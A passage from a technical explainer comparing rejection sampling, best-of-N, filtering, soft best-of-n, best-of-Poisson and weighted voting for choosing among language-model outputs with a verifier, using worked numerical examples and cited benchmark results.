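Making the rule stricter raises accuracy as long as the newly rejected candidates are worse than the average candidate accepted before the change. Because this difference in quality is divided by $C$, a difference of the same size adds less accuracy per draw when the rule is already strict.

With a budget just above one draw, the rule accepts almost everything, so $A$ is close to $\pi$ and $q$ is the accuracy of the lowest-scoring candidates. This is the top-right corner of the ROC curve, where the true and false positive rates are both near 1. In the example, the lowest scorers are right 10% of the time, so accuracy initially rises by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, or 30 points per draw. It would initially rise by 40 points per draw if the lowest scorers were all wrong, and would not rise if they were as accurate as the average candidate.

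With a large budget, the rule accepts only the highest scorers, and accuracy approaches their precision. This depends on the slope of the curve at the origin, $T'(0)$. Near the origin $T$ is approximately $T'(0)F$, so $F$ cancels out of the formula for $A$, which leaves

$$A_\infty = \frac{\pi T'(0)}{\pi T'(0) + 1 - \pi}$$

The example's curve rises from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.6), a slope of 6, so the accuracy limit is 2.4/(2.4 + 0.6) = 80%. Rejection sampling reaches this limit at an average of 3.33 draws. Using more draws would mean randomly rejecting some candidates that score 0.8, which wouldn't improve accuracy. The formula assumes that the curve starts at the origin. If some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin, and a strict enough cutoff gives 100% accuracy with a finite number of draws.

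The same curve gives a much lower limit on a harder prompt. With a slope of 6, a generator that is right 10% of the time can reach only 40%. To reach 95%, it would need a slope of 171, so at the strictest cutoffs the verifier would have to be 171 times as likely to accept a correct candidate as a wrong one.

### Why early gains don't predict later ones

Results depend on how the verifier scores the worst candidates when the budget is small and the best candidates when it is large. A verifier can be good at scoring one group and bad at scoring the other.

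The example's top group contains 0.30 of all candidates, 0.24 correct and 0.06 wrong. Three hypothetical verifiers differ only in how they score this group. Verifier A gives the whole group 0.8, as before. Verifier B scores half of the group's correct candidates above the rest of the group. Verifier C scores the group's wrong candidates above its correct ones.

| Verifier | Rejection sampling, 2 draws | Rejection sampling, 3.33 draws | Strictest cutoff | Best-of-2 |
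|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 80% | 80% (3.3 draws) | 55.6% |
| B | 64% | 80% | 100% (8.3 draws) | 56.3% |
| C | 64% | 80% | 0% (16.7 draws) | 54.2% |

The three can't be told apart by their results up to 3.33 draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen with any accuracies a developer has measured using rejection sampling up to some budget. As long as the last measured accuracy is above zero and stricter cutoffs remain, one verifier consistent with all the measurements ends at 0% accuracy and another ends at 100%. If the developer knows that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, accuracy can't fall below its current level, but it may still stop rising immediately or rise to 100%.

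Best-of-N has nearly the same problem. Its accuracy at small $N$ depends slightly on the top of the score range, as the last column shows, but the differences between verifiers can be too small to measure. On one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to three draws and then diverged. A developer who picks a verifier from a test with two or three draws may therefore pick the wrong one for fifty draws.

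### The accuracy of best-of-N

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, trace best-of-N with a trained verifier to work by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. How often the chosen answer is right depends on which score comes out on top. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for scores that fall into ordered levels:

$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right) c_b$$

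Here $c_b$ is the chance that a candidate at level $b$ is correct, and $R_b$ is the share of candidates at level $b$ or lower. All $N$ candidates are at level $b$ or lower with probability $R_b^N$, so the bracketed term is the probability that the best of them is at exactly level $b$. For two draws in the example, the sum is 0.16 × 0.1 + 0.33 × 0.4 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 55.6%, and for three draws it is 64.4%.

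Dorner and colleagues derive the same quantity from the ROC curve. Let $\psi(F)$ be the share of all candidates that the rule rejects when its false positive rate is $F$. Then

$$P_N = 1 - N(1-\pi)\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF$$

The batch contains $N(1-\pi)$ wrong candidates on average, and the integral is the average chance that a wrong candidate beats the other $N-1$ candidates. So best-of-N depends on the whole curve, while rejection sampling depends on one point of it.

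With two draws, the gain over a single draw simplifies to $\pi(1-\pi)(2U - 1)$, where $U$ is the area under the ROC curve. In the example, $U$ is 0.825 and the gain is 15.6 points. With a perfect verifier, for which $U$ is 1, the second draw would add only 24 points, while rejection sampling would add 40.

To measure best-of-N on a real prompt, a researcher could draw many separate batches, but that is slow and the results are noisy. Hosseini and colleagues instead draw one pool of $M$ candidates, sort them by score, and calculate how often each would win a random batch of $N$ from the pool:

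$$\text{best-of-}N = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{N}} \sum_{i=0}^{M-N} \binom{M-i-1}{N-1}\,\alpha_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the candidate at rank $i$ is correct and 0 if not, with rank 0 the highest score. The binomial coefficient in the sum counts the batches in which this candidate has the highest score. Suppose four candidates, ranked from highest score to lowest, are correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Of the six possible pairs, the first candidate has the higher score in three, the second in two and the third in one. The first and third are correct, so best-of-2 accuracy is 4/6, or 67%.

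The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, so it is unsuitable for coarse grades. Its estimates are also less stable than one would expect from the number of batches. Hosseini and colleagues estimated best-of-64 from 128 candidates, and at those sizes one of the top two candidates has the highest score in three-quarters of the batches. The estimate for a single problem can therefore change a lot from pool to pool, although averaging over many problems reduces the noise.

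### The comparison at equal expected draws

The table compares the two methods on the worked example with verifier A.

| Average draws | Rejection sampling | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 76.0% | 64.4% |
| 4 | 80.0% (needs only 3.33) | 69.6% |
| 10 | 80.0% (needs only 3.33) | 78.9% |

Even without random handling of ties, resampling to a threshold is more accurate than best-of-2 and uses fewer draws. A plain cutoff of 0.4 gives 60% accuracy with 1.67 draws on average.

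Best-of-N uses its draws less efficiently than rejection sampling with a cutoff of 0.8. In 30% of batches of three, the first candidate scores 0.8. The other two can't beat it, but the program generates them anyway. An average of 0.81 draws per batch come after a 0.8 has appeared. In another 34% of batches, no candidate scores 0.8, and the program has to return a 0.4 or a 0.1. Rejection sampling stops at the first 0.8 and uses the draws this saves to continue when the first three candidates all score lower.

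Dorner and colleagues' proof generalizes this. A candidate is selected from a batch if it beats the highest of the other $N-1$ scores, so that score acts as a cutoff that varies from batch to batch. On average, it would reject a share $(N-1)/N$ of new candidates, the same share as a fixed cutoff that takes an average of $N$ draws to accept one. With a concave ROC curve, loosening a cutoff lets in at least as many wrong candidates as tightening it by the same amount keeps out. The varying cutoff therefore lets in at least as many wrong candidates as the fixed one.

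A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, which here means that a higher score never goes with a lower chance of being correct. Calibrated scores always meet this condition. The result also applies only to a single prompt, and it requires a rule that takes exactly $N$ draws on average. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Dorner and colleagues state that rejection sampling outperforms best-of-N for fixed compute, without mentioning concavity.

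Best-of-N can beat rejection sampling when the verifier's curve isn't concave, as with Verifier C, which gives its highest score to wrong answers. To average ten draws per answer, rejection sampling must accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wrong answers with the highest score are 6% of all candidates, so they make up 60% of those accepted, and accuracy is 40%. Best-of-10 reaches 52.2% because many batches of ten contain none of these wrong answers. A developer who knew the curve would instead set the looser cutoff and get 80% accuracy with a third of the draws.

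At very large budgets, best-of-N approaches the same limit $A_\infty$ as rejection sampling if the ROC curve is smooth near the origin. The limit comes from the verifier's mistakes, since 99.4% of batches of ten in the example contain a correct answer. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to the generator's coverage, using coverage and the ROC curve to calculate how far a sampling method falls short of the best achievable average reward.

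The same limit may apply to training. Suppose reinforcement learning gives the generator a reward of 1 for every answer that passes the cutoff and 0 for the rest, minus a penalty for moving away from its original distribution. Dorner and colleagues show that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible model produces the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling. It would need only one draw per answer but would be no more accurate than rejection sampling.

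### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. Each generator's prompt included five example solutions. The verifier generated reasoning about an answer before grading it from 0 to 10. In the main setup, the score was the average of five grades.

One experiment used 1,000 scored answers for each of a small set of questions. The formulas predicted the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-N very closely. On one GSM8K question, with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, the prediction errors were below one percentage point. Rejection sampling was consistently more accurate than best-of-N on this question with both verifiers, even though one verifier's ROC curve wasn't fully concave. But the experiment used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the ROC curves and to simulate the two methods. Since the formulas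 are exact, close agreement was almost guaranteed. It confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that a curve estimated from one sample predicts accuracy on another.

The experiments on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets are more informative, since the theory doesn't cover averages over many questions with one shared cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B generated the answers, and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B scored them. Dorner and colleagues plotted each method's average accuracy against its average number of draws. On both datasets, rejection sampling was more accurate with few draws, and best-of-N reached similar accuracy with more. There is no figure for the gap in the main text. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well with few draws and differed only with more, which is consistent with the theory.

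Two details of the setup affect the comparison. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 draws, and if no answer had passed by then, it returned an empty answer that counted as wrong. Returning the highest-scoring of the 25 would have been at least as accurate without more draws, so the experiment slightly understates how well rejection sampling could do with that fallback. Many answers also received the maximum score, so one often passed even the strictest cutoff within a few draws. Rejection sampling therefore could not use a larger budget, and best-of-N could catch up.

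### Practical advantages of best-of-N

The average number of draws leaves out much of what matters to someone running a system. Best-of-N makes exactly $N$ generations and $N$ verifier calls, so the developer knows the number of calls for every prompt in advance. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that with rejection sampling, the cutoff controls the number of calls only indirectly, and candidates are difficult to generate in parallel.

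Waiting times under rejection sampling have a long tail. With a cutoff of 0.8 in the example, half the runs finish within two draws, but 1% need more than thirteen. In a batch of 1,000 such prompts, the slowest typically takes about twenty draws, one after another. On a harder prompt, where 2% of candidates pass, rejection sampling takes 50 draws on average. Best-of-3 takes only as long as the slowest of three parallel generations.

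One compromise is to draw several candidates in parallel each round and stop after the first round in which at least one passes. With rounds of three and a cutoff of 0.8, the example takes 1.5 rounds and 4.6 draws on average, and accuracy is still 80%. Compared with drawing one at a time, this more than halves the waiting time but uses 37% more draws. It is more accurate than best-of-5, which scores 73.0% but needs only one round.

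Best-of-N also needs no cutoff, so a change in the score's scale doesn't affect it. If a new version of the verifier halved every score in the example, a developer using rejection sampling would have to halve the cutoff too. A cutoff that works for one prompt may also be far too strict or too lenient for another, a problem covered in a later section.

Finally, best-of-N always returns an answer. This helps on most benchmarks, where a blank scores the same as a mistake. It can be a disadvantage elsewhere, because the user isn't warned when all $N$ candidates are poor.

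These advantages probably explain much of how developers use the two methods. According to Dorner and colleagues, Anthropic used best-of-N in the high-compute mode of Claude 4, while developers routinely use rejection sampling to produce synthetic training data. In data production, nobody is waiting for a particular answer, so developers can leave a prompt unanswered if it takes too long.

### Filtering a fixed batch

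A system can also draw a fixed batch and apply a cutoff to it. It discards every candidate below the cutoff, returns one of the others at random, and gives no answer if none is left. Iyengar shows that the probability of returning a correct answer is

$$S_N = \frac{\pi T}{Z}\left(1 - (1-Z)^N\right)$$

The fraction is the precision of the cutoff, and the bracketed term is the chance that at least one candidate passes. With three draws and a cutoff of 0.8, the example gives 0.8 × 0.657 = 52.6%, compared with 64.4% for best-of-3. The two methods do equally well when at least one candidate scores 0.8. In the other 34.3% of batches, filtering returns nothing, while best-of-3 returns a lower-scoring answer that is correct about a third of the time. Those correct answers account for the entire 11.8-point difference.

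A cutoff therefore helps only when the program can use it to save draws. Checking samples one at a time and stopping at the first that passes gives the same 52.6% with an average of 2.19 draws instead of three. Iyengar measured this saving on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, by simulating runs from measured success rates. Each problem's public tests served as the verifier. Stopping at the first accepted solution used 5–25% less of the budget and changed the success rate by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point. At the largest budget, the success rate was 15.2% with early stopping and 15.3% without it. Using the saved draws on problems not yet solved raised it to 16.0%. The gain is small partly because most of the problems were never solved by any generator.

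The best cutoff for filtering depends on the size of the batch. In the example, having no cutoff is best for a single draw, because rejecting the only candidate guarantees a failure. A cutoff of 0.4 is best for two or three draws, and 0.8 is best for four or more. Iyengar found a similar pattern on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, where a language model estimated the chance that each of an agent's patches was correct. With one patch per bug, a cutoff of 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which chose cutoffs from a labelled sample, used no cutoff for one patch, a lenient cutoff for two and a stricter one for four or more.

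As the batch grows, wrong acceptances become the main source of error. With three draws and a cutoff of 0.8, at least one correct candidate passes in 56.1% of batches, and filtering returns a correct answer in 52.6%. With twenty draws, at least one correct candidate passes in 99.6% of batches, but filtering returns a correct answer in just under 80%, because only 80% of the candidates that pass the cutoff are correct.

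Whether filtering is worse than best-of-N also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a blank. Filtering three draws at a threshold of 0.8 gives a wrong answer 13.1% of the time, against 35.6% for best-of-3. If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns zero and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, filtering has the higher average score when $c$ is greater than about 0.52. That condition is easy to meet for a system that can pass unanswered questions to a person.

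### When the top score is more reliable than the average accepted one

Filtering treats all accepted candidates alike, so its precision is the average over everything above the cutoff. With a large batch, the accuracy of best-of-N is the precision at the top of the score range. If a higher score always means a better chance of being correct, best-of-N is at least as accurate as filtering the same batch at any cutoff. Iyengar found this pattern on SWE-Bench Verified, where choosing the highest-scoring of two or more patches fixed more bugs than any of the cutoffs tested.

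Verifier C is the opposite case. If the program filters ten draws at a cutoff that accepts the whole top group, it returns a correct answer 77.7% of the time. Best-of-10 does so only 52.2% of the time, because it picks one of the high-scoring wrong answers whenever the batch contains one, and larger batches are more likely to contain one.

Iyengar reports a result that may show a real problem with picking the highest-scoring answer, using a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time for batches of 4 to 64, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA's science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when answers were accepted after a single judge call. The two methods used different verifiers as well as different selection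 rules, so the GPQA result might reflect a poor combined score rather than a problem with picking the maximum.

A developer needs labelled answers from the top of the score range to find out which case applies, but these are scarce. The answer best-of-N picks from a batch of 64 usually comes from the top few percent of scores. When Iyengar replaced the measured tail of the score distribution on SWE-Bench Verified with a normal curve, the prediction for best-of-N went from about 5 points too high to 7 points too low.

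## The case for soft weighting

Under a step rule, a text that scores below the cutoff can never appear. This hardly matters for an arithmetic problem, since one correct answer is as good as another. But a developer who wants stories, conversational replies or training examples may prefer text that scores well but still varies and resembles what the generator would have written. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) describes the goal as shifting a model's distribution toward high-scoring outputs while keeping diversity or closeness to the original. A verifier can also be wrong, and a soft rule limits how much any one score can change the output.

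These aims lead to a trade-off, which researchers usually write as

$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the generator}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the generator's distribution. Soft weighting is meant to maximize an objective that includes this penalty, while the earlier comparisons of thresholds and best-of-N covered only accuracy and compute.

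### The tilted distribution

The distribution that maximizes this trade-off multiplies the generator's probability for each text by an exponential function of its score:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{P(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,e^{s(y')/\beta}}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the generator's probability for text $y$, and $s(y)$ is the score of $y$. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call $P^*$ the exponentially tilted distribution, and the next section explains why a limit on KL divergence leads to an exponential. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh show that any other distribution falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $P^*$.

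The number $\beta$ is the temperature, and it works as it does in the exponential acceptance rule. When $\beta$ is near 0, only the highest-scoring text remains, and when it is very high, the output matches the generator's. Some papers use $\lambda$ for the temperature, and others use it for the inverse, $1/\beta$.

The table applies the formula to the worked example, in which the generator's outputs get calibrated scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%.

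| Inverse temperature $1/\beta$ | Share scoring 0.1 | Share scoring 0.4 | Share scoring 0.8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (generator alone) | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 28.4% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 25.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 11.5% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 98.1% | 79.2% |

Suppose a generator writes a particular text once in 1,000 attempts and the text scores 0.4. Soft weighting at an inverse temperature of 5 would make it appear about once in 2,600, while a cutoff of 0.8 would exclude it.

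Liu and colleagues treat $\beta$ as a measure of trust in the reward model. They recommend a small value when the model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise. In practice, they choose the value that does best on validation data. A later section covers how well this protects against wrong high scores.

Sampling directly from $P^*$ isn't feasible. A language model writes one token at a time, and adjusting the next token's probabilities correctly would require adding up the weights of every possible continuation. The number of continuations grows exponentially with length, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Practical methods therefore generate whole responses first and use the scores afterwards.

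### Rejection sampling with an exponential rule

The exponential acceptance rule from the first section, $w(s) = e^{(s - s_{\max})/\beta}$, samples from $P^*$ exactly. It needs an upper bound on the score because it divides every multiplier by the largest possible one so that no value exceeds 1. If the assumed bound is higher than any real score, the output is still exact but takes more draws. In the example, the highest score is 0.8, and with an inverse temperature of 5 the rule takes 2.84 draws on average. A developer who knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1 would use a bound of 1. The rule would then keep only 37% of the texts scoring 0.8, and the average would rise to 7.71 draws.

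If the assumed bound is too low, the output changes. With a bound of 0.4, the formula gives a value above 1 for a score of 0.8, so the program can only accept every output with that score. It also accepts every output that scores 0.4, and accuracy falls from 73.0% to 53.5%. If a reward model has no fixed range, a developer has to guess the bound or estimate it from samples, whereas a step rule doesn't need one.

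The expected number of draws is the largest multiplier divided by the average multiplier over everything the generator writes. In the example that is 54.6/19.3, or 2.84. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected number of draws as the bound on the multiplier itself, which would be 54.6 here, but that is right only if the average multiplier is 1.

Real text can require many more draws. As the temperature approaches 0, the expected number of draws approaches one divided by the probability of the highest-scoring text. In the example, the limit is 3.33 draws because 30% of the candidates share the top score. If the best text had a probability of one in a million, the limit would be a million draws. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* names low acceptance rates as the main difficulty of true rejection sampling, since the largest ratio between target and generator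 probabilities often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### How much accuracy a soft rule gives up

The swap argument for fallback calls also shows that, with calibrated scores, no acceptance rule can be more accurate than a step rule that takes the same average number of draws. The next table shows how much less accurate the exponential rule is. As before, the step rule breaks ties at its cutoff at random to match that average.

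| Inverse temperature | Expected draws | Exponential rule | Step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 1.87 | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 2.84 | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

At an inverse temperature of 5, both rules keep every candidate that scores 0.8, and these make up 85.1% of the answers they return. The step rule's remaining answers all score 0.4, while the exponential rule's also include some that score 0.1, which make up 3.4% of all its answers. An answer that scores 0.1 is 30 percentage points less likely to be correct than one that scores 0.4, which accounts for the one-point gap in accuracy.

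So a steep soft exponential rule loses almost no accuracy in this example. A developer can use one to keep some variety, or when it's unclear exactly where a cutoff should go. A gentle exponential loses more than five points at an inverse temperature of 2.

Whether an inverse temperature is steep depends on the spread of the scores. If a different verifier gave the same three groups scores of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.58, an inverse temperature of 5 would barely distinguish them. It would have to be 50 to give the same output as before.

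*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) analyses how much accuracy is lost by choosing at random in a simpler setting, where each question has only two possible answers. The weights give log-odds in favour of the correct answer, which are normally distributed across questions. If the distribution has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, always choosing the answer with more weight is right 84% of the time. Choosing at random in proportion to the weights is right about 70% of the time, by the paper's approximation. Multiplying all the log-odds by an increasingly large number closes the gap, but only because the random choice then almost always picks the answer with more weight. In this model, randomness doesn't help a developer who wants only the correct answer.

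### Soft best-of-n

Exponential rejection sampling has an unpredictable running time and needs a bound on the score. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, avoid both problems with a fixed batch:

1. The generator writes $n$ independent responses, and the verifier scores each one.
2. The program gives response $i$ the selection probability

$$\frac{e^{s_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j/\beta}}$$

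3. It draws one response with these probabilities and returns it.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores don't need a maximum or a zero point. When the temperature is close to 0, the method almost always picks the highest-scoring response, as best-of-$n$ does. When the temperature is very high, every response has nearly the same chance, so the output is effectively a single draw from the generator and the other $n-1$ draws are wasted.

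Li and colleagues used the same selection step a year earlier. Their verifier, a small linear function of the generator's internal activations, takes seconds to train. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, they report 17% higher accuracy than the base model, Code-LLaMA-7B. That comparison shows the value of scoring several candidates, but it does not show whether choosing randomly among them is better than taking the highest-scoring one.

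Soft best-of-2 does worse than plain best-of-2 in the worked example. If the two candidates score 0.4 and 0.8, soft best-of-2 at an inverse temperature of 5 returns the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, while plain best-of-2 always returns it. Over all possible pairs, soft best-of-2 is right 52.9% of the time and plain best-of-2 55.6%.

Soft best-of-2 also falls well short of the 73.0% accuracy of the tilted distribution it approximates, because 49% of pairs contain no response scored 0.8 for the weights to select. With ten candidates, soft best-of-n is right about 71% of the time, close to the target. Exponential rejection sampling matches the target exactly with an average of 2.84 draws, but it has to make them one after another.

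### How quickly soft best-of-n approaches its target

Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the target and the output, $P_n$, is at most

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, P_n) \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{V}{n}\right)$$

where $V$ is the variance of $e^{s/\beta}$ over the generator's responses, divided by the square of its mean. The right-hand side is at most $V/n$, so the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The proof assumes independent responses from a fixed generator, a finite set of possible outputs and a fixed temperature. It assumes nothing about whether the scores are right.

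For scores between 0 and 1, a second bound holds whatever the distribution of scores:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, P_n) \le \frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

The general bound grows very quickly as the temperature falls. At an inverse temperature of 5, it takes 367 candidates to guarantee a divergence below 0.1. Under the first bound, which uses the actual scores in the example ($V$ = 1.46), 14 candidates are enough. With 16 candidates, the general bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only for inverse temperatures up to about 2. Steep soft rules, which lose the least accuracy, therefore have the weakest guarantee.

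The average score converges too. Verdun and colleagues show that, for scores between 0 and 1, it falls short of the target's average by at most a fraction $M/(M+n)$ of that average. The constant $M$ is one less than the expected number of draws for exponential rejection sampling with a score bound of 1, so here it is 6.71. With ten candidates the bound is 40%, but the actual shortfall in the example is about 3%.

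Verdun and colleagues also claim that convergence in KL divergence can't be faster than $1/n$, but it is faster in their own example. The example has two possible outputs with scores of 0 and 1, and their formula for the exact divergence is proportional to $1/n$. With equally likely outputs, a temperature of 1 and a single candidate, the formula gives 0.214. The correct value is 0.111, because soft best-of-1 is just the generator, and that is the generator's divergence from the target. Direct calculation gives 0.030 for two candidates and 0.007 for four, so the divergence falls to about a quarter each time $n$ doubles. The $1/n$ results still hold as upper bounds.

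Plain best-of-n has only one setting, the whole number $n$, and doesn't approach a given tilted distribution as $n$ grows. Verdun and colleagues illustrate the difference with three possible outputs, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stayed clearly below the best available trade-off between score and KL divergence until $n$ reached about 50. Adjusting the temperature along with $n$ could keep soft best-of-n close to that trade-off.

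Both methods work less well on long responses. Verdun and colleagues model a text as $m$ independent parts and score it by the average of the parts' scores. In a long text, good and bad parts tend to cancel out, so most complete texts have nearly the same score, and the number of samples needed for a fixed improvement grows exponentially with $m$. They note that real text doesn't consist of independent parts, but the result is still one reason to weight unfinished answers instead, which a later section covers.

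### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues' method, best-of-Poisson, approximates a tilted distribution without random selection among the candidates. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1 and generates that many candidates. It then returns the highest scorer, as ordinary best-of-n would. The batch size is fixed before generation starts, so the candidates can be generated in parallel. On average, the method generates $\mu + 1$ candidates.

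The exponential comes from the random batch size. Let each candidate's score be its percentile among the generator's responses, so that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first candidate scores at most $x$ with probability $x$. The chance that none of the extra candidates scores above $x$ is $e^{-\mu(1-x)}$, because on average $\mu(1-x)$ of them do, and their number also follows a Poisson distribution. Multiplying these gives the probability that the winner scores at most $x$, and differentiating the product gives the density of the winning score:

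$$q(x) = (1 + \mu x)\,e^{\mu(x-1)}$$

A tilted distribution has a density proportional to $e^{x/\beta}$, so the method's density differs from it mainly by the factor $1 + \mu x$. The method's average winning percentile is $1 - 1/\mu + (1 - e^{-\mu})/\mu^2$. Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that its KL divergence from the generator was never more than 0.007 above the minimum for that average, which the tilted distribution achieves.

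Plain best-of-n also comes close to the minimum on this measure. With evenly spread scores, best-of-2 is only 0.02 above it. The main practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is that $\mu$ can take any positive value, so a developer can, for example, set the strength of selection between that of one candidate and that of two. Soft best-of-n allows the same fine control but has two settings to tune.

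The guarantee holds for percentiles, but converting raw scores to percentiles changes the target distribution. If the best response in a thousand has a far higher raw score than the second best, tilting by raw score could give it nearly all the weight, while tilting by percentile gives the two almost the same weight.

Best-of-Poisson isn't more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws. In the worked example, it is right 52.7% of the time with an average of two draws, compared with 55.6% for best-of-2. In 37% of cases the Poisson number is 0, so the program returns the first candidate regardless of its score.

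### Score-weighted voting

Voting can use soft weights too. Plain majority voting, also called self-consistency, generates several solutions and returns the most common final answer. Score-weighted voting, as in the first section, weights each solution's vote by its score.

In the arithmetic example, three solutions ending in 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, narrowly outweighed a single solution ending in 15 that scored 0.8. A group can win even if every solution in it has a low score, since ten solutions that score 0.1 would also outweigh the single 0.8.

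The totals also depend on where the score scale starts. If the verifier added 1 to every score, the totals would be 3.9 for 12 and 1.8 for 15, and the vote would be closer to a simple count.

If each solution's vote is weighted by $e^{s/\beta}$, a high temperature $\beta$ gives majority voting and a very low one gives best-of-N. At an inverse temperature $1/\beta$ of 5, the solution ending in 15 has 77% of the total weight, so it wins the vote. Soft best-of-4 would return 15 in 77% of cases and 12 in the rest. Because the vote always returns the answer with the most weight, it loses the variety that soft best-of-N is designed to keep, and it converges to a single answer as the number of samples grows.

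### Experiments on weighted voting

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the main selection methods on the same pools of solutions. They generated the solutions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and scored them with a 1.5B verifier trained on mathematics problems to score correct solutions higher than wrong ones. They tested the methods on two years of AIME (an American mathematics competition for schools), the mathematics part of LiveBench, and the science questions of GPQA. The table gives accuracy in percent with 32 solutions per question.

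| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Pessimistic verification, the method in the last row, averages the scores in each group of matching answers and subtracts a penalty that is larger for smaller groups.

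The methods use nearly the same amount of compute. For AIME 2025, generating 32 solutions took about $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ floating-point operations per question, and scoring them added 2%. Best-of-32 and both weighted methods use the same solutions and scores.

Weighted voting beat best-of-32 on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 8.0 points. On the three mathematics benchmarks, most of this lead came from voting, since majority voting without scores also beat best-of-32. The scores added another 0.5 to 2.2 points. On GPQA, where majority voting was slightly behind best-of-32, combining votes and scores was better than using either alone.

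The 95% intervals that Montgomery and colleagues report are at most 0.6 points either way, but they cover only the noise from resampling a fixed pool of solutions. A year of AIME has 30 problems, so weighted voting's lead over majority voting on AIME 2025 is two-thirds of one problem, and a different set of problems could easily reverse it. Its lead over best-of-32 is 2.4 problems. The consistent direction of the gaps across four benchmarks is better evidence than any single gap.

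Montgomery and colleagues also tested whether a verifier that needs more compute would give better accuracy for the same total compute. Heimdall, a 32B model that writes out a check of each solution, needed $3.1 \times 10^{16}$ operations to check 32 solutions once, which is more than it took to generate them. On AIME 2025, the methods that combined voting with the small verifier were 6.1 points more accurate than Heimdall with a total of $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, and 2.5 points more accurate with $10^{16}$. Heimdall could be more accurate only with more than about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, where extra solutions no longer helped much.

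Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, found the same ranking of methods with much smaller generators. They trained 1.5B models to solve problems and to judge solutions, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. On AIME 2024, weighted voting beat both majority voting and best-of-N once there were at least eight solutions per problem, both for a model that writes short solutions and for one that reasons at length. The result also held when a model without the extra training judged its own solutions, so it doesn't depend on a specially trained verifier.

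### Why these results don't settle the question of thresholds

Voting pools evidence across samples. If several independent solutions reach the same answer, their agreement is evidence for it, which neither best-of-N nor an acceptance rule uses. When weighted voting beats best-of-N, the cause may be the pooling, the soft weights or both, so this result doesn't show that soft acceptance beats a threshold.

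A fair test would compare soft weights with 0-or-1 weights under the same voting rule. In a thresholded vote, each solution that scores at or above the cutoff counts as 1 and the others count as 0. The table from Montgomery and colleagues doesn't include a thresholded vote, nor is it one of the three methods that Sareen and colleagues compare.

The worked example shows that the thresholded version can do better. Suppose the problem has only two possible final answers, so all wrong solutions agree. This is the worst case for majority voting, because 60% of solutions are wrong. With 25 solutions, the methods compare as follows.

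| Method | Accuracy with 25 solutions |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 15% |
| Best-of-25 | 80% |
| Weighted voting | about 82% |
| Vote among solutions scoring 0.8 | about 96% |

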